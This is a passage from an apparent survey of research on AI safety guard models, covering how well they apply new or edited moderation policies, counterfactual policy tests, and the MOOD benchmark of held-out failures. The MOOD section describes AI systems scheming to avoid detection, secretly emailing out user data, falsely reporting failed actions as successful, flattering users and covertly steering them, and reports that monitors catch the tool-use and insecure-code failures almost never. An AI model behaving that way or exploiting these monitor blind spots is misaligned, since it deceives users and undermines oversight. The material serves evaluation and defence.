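| Personal privacy | close | 46 | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| Hate speech | close | 38 | 74 | 9 | 65 |
| Mental-health crises and overreliance | partial | 30 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | partial | 23 | 52 | 8 | 44 |
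| Adult content | close | 22 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Unsafe advice | partial | 15 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Help with disinformation | none | 11 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Illegal activity | close | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The averages rise with distance from MLCommons, but much of the rise seems to come from the requests being harder to classify. The base model, which had no guard training, also missed 61% of the requests in the "misleading information" category. Many of these requests may look harmless because the harm would be in a false answer, and the models saw only the request.

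Several categories don't fit the pattern. MLCommons has no general category for disinformation, yet the models missed only 11% of requests for help with it. Hate is a core MLCommons category, but Llama Guard 3 8B missed 74% of hate-speech requests.

Unfamiliar categories do not appear to be the guard's main problem, because the gap between it and its base model was wider in familiar ones. The gap averaged 41 points in the four categories with a close MLCommons counterpart and 27 points in the three with none. The two largest gaps were for adult content and hate speech, which Llama Guard's own policy covers.

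This control is imperfect because Meta trained Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests. Its judgements may reflect some of the same public ideas about harm, and it might miss unfamiliar categories for the same reason as the guard. There was also less room for a wide gap in categories where the base model itself missed many requests. Still, the rise from 3% to 75% doesn't measure how much guards depend on familiar categories.

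The financial results are similarly mixed. The models missed an average of 57% of the violations about investment advice and 11% of those in the headline-risk category, as the distance explanation predicts. But they missed fewer violations of the specialised rule on market misconduct (20%) than of the familiar rule on defamation (33%). Llama Guard 3 8B missed 47% of the defamation cases, while its base model missed none.

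### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues suspected that guards memorise their training policy because it never changes. Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training, varies the policy during training. They started with the training prompts and twelve core categories of Aegis 2.0, and made one altered copy of each example:

1. If the prompt was unsafe, they deleted between one and five categories at random, always keeping at least one that the prompt violated. They renumbered the rest, so the verdict stayed "unsafe" but the category code could change. They call this category deletion.
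2. If the prompt was safe, they asked the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite a category's guidelines so that the prompt would violate them, or to write a new category if none came close. The correct verdict then became "unsafe". They call this guideline editing.
3. If Claude judged a safe prompt to be harmless under any reasonable rule, they deleted random categories instead and left the verdict as "safe".
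4. They combined the copies with the originals and fine-tuned a small chat model on all 48,192 examples.

In one example, a user asks whether it is fine for humans to eat any animal. The question is safe under the original policy but unsafe once Claude adds a category on the ethical treatment of animals. Guideline editing produced 7,752 such reversals, 4,788 of them through a new category. A guard model that ignores the policy text can't classify both versions of an example correctly.

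The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis 2.0. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Training | Finance: precision | Finance: recall | Finance: F1 | Category F1, Aegis 2.0 | Category F1, AILuminate | Category F1, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Aegis 2.0 only | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
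| Augmented Policy Training | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut category F1 on the financial policy from 0.19 to 0.02, while Augmented Policy Training raised it to 0.39. AILuminate covers many of the same harms as Aegis 2.0 but lists them in a different order. The ordinarily trained guard caught 83% of AILuminate's unsafe prompts, but its category F1 was only 0.16. It had probably memorised which code goes with which harm, so it gave the wrong code even for harms it could detect. This memorisation, rather than a failure to understand finance, may also explain the drop to 0.02 on the financial policy.

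Category deletion addresses this by changing the codes. On its own, it raised the financial safe/unsafe F1 from 0.71 to 0.77, while only shuffling the categories gave 0.73. Guideline editing by itself gave 0.67. The guard caught every violation, but half of the content it flagged was safe. Combining deletion and editing gave 0.83. Training on duplicate examples lowered F1 to 0.67, so extra training data doesn't explain the gain, but these scores alone don't show whether the guard had learned to apply new rules or had just learned a better threshold for flagging.

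The training never turned an unsafe example into a safe one, because Liu and colleagues considered such edits too error-prone to automate. A guard trained this way has practice with rules that forbid more, but none with a policy that permits something the old one banned. The hospital needs a guard that can follow this second kind of policy, because it allows frank questions about anatomy.

The financial policy wasn't completely new to the project, either. Liu and colleagues used 800 items from the financial dataset for validation during development, and their instructions to Claude listed financial services among the areas to consider for new rules. The guard never trained on the test items, but the researchers could have adjusted their method to suit that dataset.

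Results elsewhere were weaker. With Gemma 2 2B, the method gave an F1 of 0.80 on the financial test, no better than the untrained model's 0.81, and recall on Do-Not-Answer fell from 0.74 to 0.57. On AIR-Bench, a test based on government and company rules, the 1B guard's category F1 was 0.23, compared with 0.09 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.54 for Llama Guard 3 8B, which had none of this training. On a medical-ethics test, the scores were 0.14, 0.10 and 0.30, in the same order. Varying the policy clearly helps a small model recover from ordinary fine-tuning, but doesn't make it reliably better than a larger guard with a fixed taxonomy.

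### The financial red-teaming data

The financial test is based on a 2025 study by Gehrmann and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later paper. They collected 10,400 user inputs during four exercises in which security staff, engineers and finance specialists tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. Most items had at least three annotators, whose majority vote determined the label.

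As Inan and colleagues had done with the first Llama Guard, the researchers ran each guard with its default categories and again with new ones, here financial, in the prompt. They also gave the guards 649 ordinary business questions that no guard should flag:

| Guard | Recall, default | Recall, expanded | Ordinary questions flagged, default | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
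| Llama Guard (first version) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Aegis guard | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0% | 32.8% |

The new rules barely changed how many violations Llama Guard 3 caught and made the first Llama Guard worse. Both runs used the same messages, so these guards evidently made little use of the added text.

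ShieldGemma did respond to the new text. Its recall rose from 0.00 to 0.73 on requests for investment advice, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a stock-market fund). But it also flagged a third of the ordinary business questions. The model seems to have learned from the text to flag financial topics, but not how to tell which questions the policy prohibited.

The guards also did badly on categories that were supposed to be familiar. Llama Guard 3 caught only 26% of the headline-risk violations under its default policy. Gehrmann and colleagues infer that guards fail to generalise to the financial domain even for familiar risks, and that differences in definition don't explain most of the drop. But some of their examples suggest that the definitions matter a great deal. The headline-risk category includes a question about which of two named people would win a cage match, which few general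 safety policies would prohibit.

### Poly-Guard's eight domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested many more subject areas in *POLY-GUARD*. Their dataset, also called GuardSet-X, draws on more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules and sort them into more than 400 risk categories. For each rule, a language model with weak safety training wrote violations, which the researchers then had rewritten as harmless messages on the same topic.

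This pairing keeps the shares of safe and unsafe items roughly equal, so F1 scores are easier to compare across domains than in Liu and colleagues' study. It also makes topic alone a poor clue to the right answer. Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on the data. These are some of the F1 scores, in percent:

| Guard | Messaging platforms | EU data protection law | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
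|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.7 | 50.9 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

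The scores vary widely by domain, but not according to how far each domain is from the MLCommons taxonomy. Llama Guard 4 scored 6.0 on data protection law even though it has a privacy category, while the older Llama Guard 2 scored 64.4. Llama Guard 4 did far better on finance, perhaps because Poly-Guard's finance rules concern crimes such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. The Bloomberg team's financial policy also forbids ordinary investment advice, so two tests labelled "finance" can differ greatly in how closely they match the same taxonomy.

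Kang and colleagues note that the small Llama Guard 3 had a higher average than the 8B version and conclude that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. But the small guard's scores and recall are close to 50 in every domain, which is about what random guessing would get on a balanced test. Its steady scores across domains therefore don't show that it adapts to them.

Results within one domain partly support the distance explanation. On rules from Instagram, the guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which general harm taxonomies rarely cover. But the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 with the first Llama Guard to 0.692 with Llama Guard 4, which still has no general misinformation category.

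Several of the 19 guards are commercial moderation services with fixed categories, including Microsoft's, which scored zero on finance. A low score from such a service shows that its categories don't cover a domain, but doesn't measure the ability to follow a written policy.

### New policy, new domain or harder items?

Moving from a general safety test to a financial one changes the policy's rules and the messages' vocabulary at once, and the violations may also be subtler. Annotators may make more mistakes when definitions require legal or financial knowledge, and each wrong label lowers the score of a guard that answered correctly.

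The apparent gap between general safety and finance shrank considerably when researchers changed the items in the Bloomberg test. Llama Guard 3 caught 23% of the violations in the 2025 data with the expanded policy, and the 8B version caught 55% of those in the updated data that Liu and colleagues used. The largest category in the 2025 data was attempts to override a system's instructions, with 1,687 inputs. The expanded policy had no rule against these attempts, and the updated data has no such category.

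Comparing a guard with its base model helps isolate the effect of guard training, because harder items and wrong labels affect both models. Majumdar and colleagues made this comparison on a random sample of Bluesky posts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with Bluesky's full policy, while its base model reached 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a policy-conditioned guard, scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its base model, so guards with a fixed taxonomy aren't the only ones that can score below their base models. However, both guards were designed mainly for chatbot conversations, so the switch to social media posts could explain much of the gap.

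Other researchers have kept the domain familiar and changed the policy text. In a second paper, *AdaGuard*, Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One set aside 20 categories from public safety datasets and wrote new policy descriptions for them. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 71.8 on Aegis 2.0 and 73.7 on these held-out policies, while ShieldGemma 9B scored 73.7 on Aegis 2.0 and 71.2 on the held-out policies. The 20 categories were new to the guard that Rad and colleagues trained, but other guards may well have learned similar ones from public data. Their scores were stable, as one would expect if new wording for familiar harms poses little difficulty.

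Feng and colleagues found a pattern like UniGuard's. Their AdaGuard outscored the other local models on AdaptiveSafety, the collection of policies they designed it for, but scored below DynaGuard on DynaBench. The two collections differ in their messages as well as their policies, so the cause is uncertain.

Piao and colleagues removed that uncertainty by testing image guards on the same pictures under five policies, after training each guard on just one of them. A guard fine-tuned on the most permissive policy labeled every image safe, as expected, since that policy allowed every image. The reverse case is more informative. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy severely reduced accuracy on the two most permissive ones. Reinforcement learning reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. Because the pictures were the same in all five tests, a new domain or harder images cannot explain the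 losses.

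## Tests that change the policy and keep the content

A counterfactual policy test keeps the content fixed and edits the policy so that the right answer changes. Suppose a tester submits the request for ten hotel reviews twice, once with the travel website's full policy and once with the fraud rule deleted. Because the request is identical both times, a change from "unsafe" to "safe" must come from the edit, apart from any randomness in the guard's output. If the guard outputs "unsafe" both times, it failed to apply the edited policy.

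The best way to score such a test is to count the pairs in which the guard gets both verdicts right. A guard that ignores the policy still gets 50% of the verdicts right, but completes no pairs. A guard that guesses at random also gets 50% right, but completes 25% of the pairs. A paired score far below 25% suggests that the guard gives the same verdict under both policies. Testers also need policy edits that change the correct verdict from safe to unsafe, as well as the reverse, because a guard that calls everything safe passes any test that only deletes violated rules.

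Some confounds remain. If a tester deletes one rule but another still covers the content, "unsafe" is still the correct answer and the tester's "safe" label is wrong. A policy's wording can also hint at the answer. For example, a guard might learn to flag more content whenever a policy mentions "zero tolerance", without applying any of the policy's rules.

### Deleting only the violated rule

In *LPG*, Li and colleagues ran a deletion test on DynaBench, the collection of mostly business rules behind the DynaGuard models. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted every rule the conversation violated, and left the rest of the list in place, so that the right answer became "safe". They compared DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, which they ran with and without written reasoning:

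| Model | Verdict changes to "safe" after the deletion | F1 with the full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 55.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 56.6% |

DynaGuard kept its "unsafe" verdict in nearly two thirds of cases, although it is the only specialised guard of the three. Li and colleagues infer that specialised training has "eroded" an ability that general models retain. The comparison can't establish this, because DynaGuard-8B has about twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and must have started from a different model, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

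The 64% for Qwen3-4B is also hard to interpret, because the published definition doesn't specify whether the percentage covers all the violating conversations or only those the model flagged at first. If it covers all of them, a model that rarely flags anything has an advantage. Qwen3-4B's accuracy and F1 together imply that its correct "unsafe" verdicts made up only about 7% of the test set. The comparison between the reasoning version and DynaGuard is more reliable. Their correct "unsafe" verdicts made up about 21% and 18% of the test set, so infrequent flagging doesn't explain the reasoning model's 82%.

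However, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's average time per item across two benchmarks from 0.24 seconds to 8.4 seconds, which is too long for many live chats.

Li and colleagues also reordered the rules, which shouldn't change any answer. On a sample from Poly-Guard's dataset, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B's fell from 75.6% to 72.8%, while its reasoning version stayed at about 77%. Although DynaGuard lost more accuracy than Qwen3-4B, its verdicts changed less often, with 86.7% the same in every order, compared with 79.6% of Qwen3-4B's.

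### Removing the whole policy

In the same paper, removing the entire policy made all three models answer "safe" almost every time. Their F1 scores fell below 6% and their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. This result seems to contradict the deletion test, and it means the models do use the policy text. The effect is easy to see on DynaBench because many of its violations, such as offering a discount, are harmless unless a rule forbids them.

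The two results are consistent if DynaGuard uses the policy only roughly. A list of rules may prompt it to look for rule-breaking, and some conversations may look like rule-breaking whatever the rules are, such as when a customer keeps pressing a chatbot until it gives in. DynaGuard would then label these conversations "safe" with no policy and "unsafe" with almost any policy. It may instead read one of the remaining rules broadly enough to cover the conversation. Or an empty policy may be so unlike its training prompts that we can learn little from its answers in that case.

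A tester could separate these explanations by replacing the policy with an equally long list of unrelated rules. If DynaGuard still answered "unsafe", any list of rules would be enough to trigger the verdict. A large gap between scores with and without a policy doesn't show that a guard applies individual rules.

### LPG's own out-of-distribution tests

Li and colleagues then built a guard, LPG-4B. It reasons in ten unwritten internal steps, then gives a verdict and lists the numbers of any violated rules. They trained it on 40,041 examples from DynaBench, Poly-Guard's dataset and five general safety datasets. For the general datasets, they rewrote each category as a one-sentence rule. They paired each example with a newly drawn, shuffled list of rules that included every rule the example violated.

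LPG's accuracy was 73.9% on the original DynaBench and 72.2% on an edited version, in which half of the policies were shuffled and the violated rules were deleted from 30% of the unsafe examples. LPG was clearly more robust than the smaller DynaGuard-4B, which fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. But DynaGuard-8B, which had done badly in the deletion test, scored 71.8% on the edited version, almost the same as LPG. Fewer than a third of the items have a changed label, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how either guard handles deletions.

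The "out-of-distribution" tests use HarmBench and WildGuardTest, neither of which comes with a policy. Li and colleagues wrote policy rules from each benchmark's own categories and paired each item with four to ten of them. For unsafe items, the rules always included the violated category. LPG had an F1 of 96.4% on HarmBench and 84.1% on WildGuardTest, compared with 86.3% and 81.1% for DynaGuard-4B.

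These scores are good evidence that LPG recognises harmful content in new prompts, but almost no evidence that it can apply new policies. BeaverTails and Aegis, two of LPG's training sources, cover much the same harms as the tests. A guard that ignored the list and flagged anything generally harmful would be right nearly every time, because the list always includes the relevant rule. HarmBench also contains only harmful behaviours, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Flagging 298 of the 320 behaviours gives exactly the reported score. Deleting the violated category from half of the lists would have made it possible to test with the same data whether LPG uses the policy.

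The third outside test, PolicyGuardBench, is the only one that supplies its own written policies, which are for agents that use websites. LPG's advantage nearly disappears on this test. It scored 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B and 77.6% for GuardReasoner-8B, which is classed in the paper as a guard with a static policy.

### One picture under several policies

Image benchmarks have taken this method further, because the same picture can be acceptable in a medical textbook and unacceptable on a children's website. For SafeEditBench, Piao and colleagues had people label images under five policies written by Google's Gemini. The set has about 60 pairs, each made by using an image editor to turn an unsafe image into a safe twin, for example by changing a weapon into a camera. Because the twins look similar and the policies differ, it is hard to judge the images correctly from the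 general look of a scene or a fixed idea of harm.

The researchers compared guards on these policies and on the benchmark that belongs to their training data, LlavaGuard's:

| Model | LlavaGuard's benchmark (familiar policy) | SafeEditBench (new policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B, fine-tuned on LlavaGuard's data | 84.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after reinforcement learning on the same data | 71.8 | 45.6 |

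Both guards scored higher than the general model on the familiar policy but lower on the new ones. Reinforcement learning produced a smaller gain on the familiar policy but avoided most of the loss on the new ones. A variant trained on edited image pairs scored 49.4 on SafeEditBench, barely above the general model.

SafeEditBench's scores are harder to interpret than its design suggests. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a guard that flags every image gets an F1 of about 74%. None of the eleven models in the main comparison scored higher. Under the most permissive policy, every image is safe, and Llama Guard got a perfect score, but it scored zero under three of the other four policies.

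The benchmark is also too small to measure modest effects. Piao and colleagues call the losses on the two most permissive policies severe, but the scores fell from the untrained model's 47.5 to 40.7 on one and from 20.6 to 19.2 on the other. The larger drop amounts to about eight images.

#### PolicyShiftBench

PolicyShiftBench, the test set in *PolicyShiftGuard*, has 2,000 items built from 265 images, so each image appears with seven or eight different prompts on average. Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each category of risk, and an image counts as unsafe if any policy blocks it. The policies come from realistic settings such as a family website, a news archive or a lingerie shop.

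The researchers separated what an image shows from whether it's allowed. Three AI models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contains a real weapon or has a medical purpose. The researchers wrote each policy as a short computer program and applied it to the majority answers. People who judged a sample agreed with the resulting labels 88% to 90% of the time.

Of the 28 policies, 16 also appear in the training data for the researchers' own guards and 12 don't. The paired score counts two prompts with the same image as correct only if the model gets both right. All figures are percentages:

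| Model | Accuracy, 16 policies | Paired score, 16 policies | Accuracy, 12 policies | Paired score, 12 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1 | 4.2 | 52.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |

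GuardReasoner-VL-3B has an average F1 of 59%, but its paired scores are far below the 25% that coin tosses would give, so it almost always repeats its verdict when the policy changes. The same is true of Llama Guard 4. These results come closest in this section to showing that some guards ignore their policy.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 16 points less accurate on the 12 policies it hadn't trained on than on the 16 it had. The new policies aren't harder, since people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all did better on them, though some only slightly. The drop is good evidence that part of the guard's skill was specific to its training policies. Still, training raised its accuracy by 32 points on the training policies and by 19 points on the new ones, so more than half of the gain carried over. For the 3B version, only about a quarter of the gain carried over.

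Even the 12 unfamiliar policies resemble the training policies. They combine familiar conditions in new ways, using the same seven categories and factual questions. The medical policy on nudity, for instance, makes an exception for medical and educational images, and so does the "creative freedom" policy in the training data. Three categories have only one unfamiliar policy each, so the paired score on unfamiliar policies depends mainly on the other four.

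### Exceptions and invented vocabularies

Most of these edits switch a rule on or off, or change what it covers. Real policies also contain rules that modify other rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes three policies for each of 1,000 conversations, one at each of three levels, in ten subject areas adapted from AILuminate. At the first level, each rule stands alone. Some rules match the conversation's topic but don't apply to it, which reveals when a guard is only matching topics. The second level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The third rewrites everything in the vocabulary of an invented framework, which the policy explains.

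A model must name every violated rule and no others. General harm detection is of little use here, because knowing that a conversation is harmful doesn't identify which six or so of up to 39 rules it breaks. The table shows how often the list was exactly right:

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
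| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that exceptions and conditions are substantially harder than separate rules. For GPT-5.5, longer policies could explain the drop. The average policy has 16 rules at the first level and 29 at the second. If errors on different rules are independent, the model's scores of 54.0% and 35.3% at those levels both correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule. At the third level, with 33 rules, accuracy per rule falls to 94%, so the invented vocabulary seems to make each rule harder.

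OpenAI's guard had more trouble with combined rules. By the same calculation, its accuracy per rule fell from 94% to 87% and then to 83%. When the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with the context needed to apply it, its score at the second level rose from 2% to 42%. This means it could often apply a single rule with an exception but couldn't handle a whole policy of such rules at once.

Invented vocabulary is one of the best ways to make a policy unfamiliar, because no training data can contain its definitions. But the three levels also differ in length, and a different AI model wrote the policies for each, so vocabulary may not explain the whole drop. Extra reasoning helped most where the policy was least familiar. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting tested made little difference at the first level, but added 5.5 points at the second and 14.5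 at the third, on a more lenient score that accepts nearly correct lists.

### When the edits themselves become familiar

Counterfactual tests can expose guards that ignore their policy, and developers can also train guards on the same kind of policy edits. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a text and image guard from the Chinese company Ant Group. For some of its training data, the researchers kept an item the same and edited the policy. They widened or narrowed rules, added exemptions, changed how much evidence of intent a rule requires, or changed which rule takes priority. They then relabelled the item under the edited policy. Its label could stay the same, change from safe to unsafe, or change from unsafe to safe. Augmented Policy Training avoids changes from unsafe to safe. The researchers also had a language model write new rules, such as a ban on some behaviour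 in sport.

Their test has 2,000 items, 500 for each way the label can change or stay the same. The table gives accuracy in percent, with SingGuard in its slower mode, which checks the rules one by one:

| Usual label → label under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B with reasoning | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4 | 64.8 | 75.8 |
| Safe → safe | 94.4 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
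| Unsafe → safe | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 70.9 | 74.2 |

SingGuard flagged about 21 points more of the real violations than Qwen3-VL-8B, and its false alarm rate was about two points higher. Lowering the threshold for flagging would probably have raised false alarms much more, so SingGuard seems better at enforcing the rules it is given. But it was no better at allowing content that is usually forbidden, even though its training included many such examples. By this measure, a hospital that permits frank discussion of anatomy would gain nothing from the training. The test creates these cases by leaving out the relevant rule, so it doesn't measure how well SingGuard handles an exemption written into a rule.

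The test's policies may all be new to SingGuard, but it was trained on the same kinds of change. The researchers used the same four combinations of labels in training and testing, and used AI models to write new rules for both. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a guard that has learned to stop applying any deleted rule, even one it hasn't seen before, has learned part of how to follow a policy.

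The guard could learn a shortcut from how the edits were made. If a model writes each new rule to fit a particular item, that rule will be closer to the item's subject than the irrelevant rules beside it. The guard could then get the right answer by checking whether any rule mentions the subject, without checking the rule's conditions. *SafePyramid* includes rules that are on topic but don't apply, which would expose this shortcut.

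The experiments with *PolicyShiftGuard* show how much the form of training can matter. In its last stage, the guard trains on 1,908 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same image, but one has a policy that blocks it and the other has a policy that allows it. The guard is penalized unless its score for "unsafe" is higher under the blocking policy by a set margin. The 7B guard reached an average F1 of 76.9% with this penalty, but only 59.2% when trained on the same extra examples without it. The last stage raised the paired score on unfamiliar policies from 57.5% to 70.4%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1% to 73.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 16 training policies, without the pairs or any shuffling of the policies, reached about 67% on the unfamiliar ones. The base model scored zero there, so most of the improvement came from training on varied policies, and the penalty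 added little to this score.

A stricter check is to test such a guard on policies that other people designed. The researchers ran PolicyShiftGuard-7B on SafeEditBench, where it scored 61.7 and its base model scored 48.7. Neither of the guards trained on LlavaGuard's data had beaten the general model there, so some of what PolicyShiftGuard-7B learned from paired policies evidently transfers. The gain was much smaller than on PolicyShiftBench's 12 unfamiliar policies, where F1 rose from 12.1 to 67.0, though the base model also had far more room to improve there.

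## Experiments that keep a kind of failure out of training

Researchers can train a guard themselves, leave out one kind of harm or failure, and test the guard on that held-out category. They then don't have to search for a harm that no developer has trained on. The category can be a well-known fault, as long as the guard's safety training contained no examples of it.

Feng and colleagues used this method to build MOOD (short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for guards and other monitors. They give two reasons for not simply testing existing guards such as Llama Guard. First, developers have trained those guards on vast safety datasets, so a tester would have to discover several new kinds of failure, a research project in itself. Second, developers would probably train their next guards on those failures, and the test would soon be out of date.

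### A deliberately narrow training set

MOOD's training set for guards has 85,164 conversations. The researchers took prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and had a language model write responses with a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model scored the actual harm, and the scores determined whether each conversation counted as safe or unsafe. MOOD also supplies 533,620 general examples of instruction-following. Anyone who submits a monitor may use only these two sets and a pretrained model.

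The test consists of seven failures that the researchers tried to keep out of both sets. The last column shows the result of their check on the guards' training set:

| Held-out failure | What the chatbot does | Test conversations | Apparent matches in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise, such as one in a simple cipher | 583 | 2.9% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed or impossible action succeeded | 1,458 | 1.4% |
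| Hidden tool use | Secretly takes an extra action, such as emailing out a user's data | 1,488 | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of giving an accurate answer | 2,203 | 0.3% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 | 7.8% |

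The first four sets use prompts unlike those in training, while the other three use familiar kinds of prompts and only the final response is unusual.

To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues wrote rules describing each failure and had a language model apply them to samples of the training and test data. For each failure, between 93% and 100% of the test conversations matched the description. They say that the match rate in the training data is usually below 1%, which is true of eight of the 14 comparisons (seven failures in two training sets). The largest exception is the controlling category, at 7.8%. If that rate were correct, the guards would have trained on about 6,600 examples of a failure that was supposed to be new.

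Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the language model that did the checking. That may be right, but all the mistakes they publish are the opposite kind, in which the model failed to recognise a genuine test conversation. The guards also did best on the controlling category, as one would expect if some examples had leaked. But they did second best on sycophancy, which had the fewest matches, so a low match rate doesn't guarantee a hard test.

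### Detectors of unfamiliar input

The researchers trained ordinary guards on this data, then added detectors that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data, not whether it is harmful.

One detector uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers trained a model to predict the words of safe conversations, so a conversation full of unexpected words gets a high score. The detector works well for sycophancy, where flattering words appear throughout the response, but badly when a chatbot lies about a failed action, because the few unusual words hardly change the average.

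Another detector uses the guard's internal activations, the numbers with which it represents a conversation. Let h be the list of activations for a new conversation, μ the average list for safe training conversations, and Σ the matrix that describes how those activations vary together. The detector's score is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to a difference in a direction where safe conversations rarely vary. The researchers then combined the guard and detector scores:

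combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the held-out failures had no influence on it. They also set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall in percent for a guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
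|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
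| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report that detectors raise recall from 39% to 45%, averages that include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the held-out failures, the guard caught 31.3%, about a third of its rate on familiar ones, and both detectors together raised recall to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for the largest part of the gain. The two tool-use sets and insecure code remained almost undetected.

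Some other detectors helped less. A group of five guards did slightly worse than a single guard because their outputs were so similar. But adding detectors can take less compute than using a larger guard, with similar results. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7% across the eight sets, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector.

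The drawback is false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar input. The researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. Developers can therefore correct this kind of error with little extra data, but only after they discover which harmless inputs cause it.

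The Swahili result also illustrates a problem for systems that rely more heavily on unfamiliarity. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from safe examples and judges safety by how typical a text is, on the grounds that jailbreaks must deviate from natural language. But typical-looking text can still be harmful, as MOOD's insecure code seems to show.

These detectors are even less suited to a change of policy, because they compare conversations, not rules. For example, a request to solve an algebra problem is ordinary chatbot traffic. If a school bans full solutions, the request looks no more unusual than before, so the detector's score would not rise.

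### From purpose-built guards to deployed ones

MOOD is a poor basis for estimating how often a commercial guard would miss a new failure. Its guards were trained to recognize harm using a single narrow dataset, whereas commercial guards are trained on many. MOOD also doesn't control what is in the underlying model's pretraining data.

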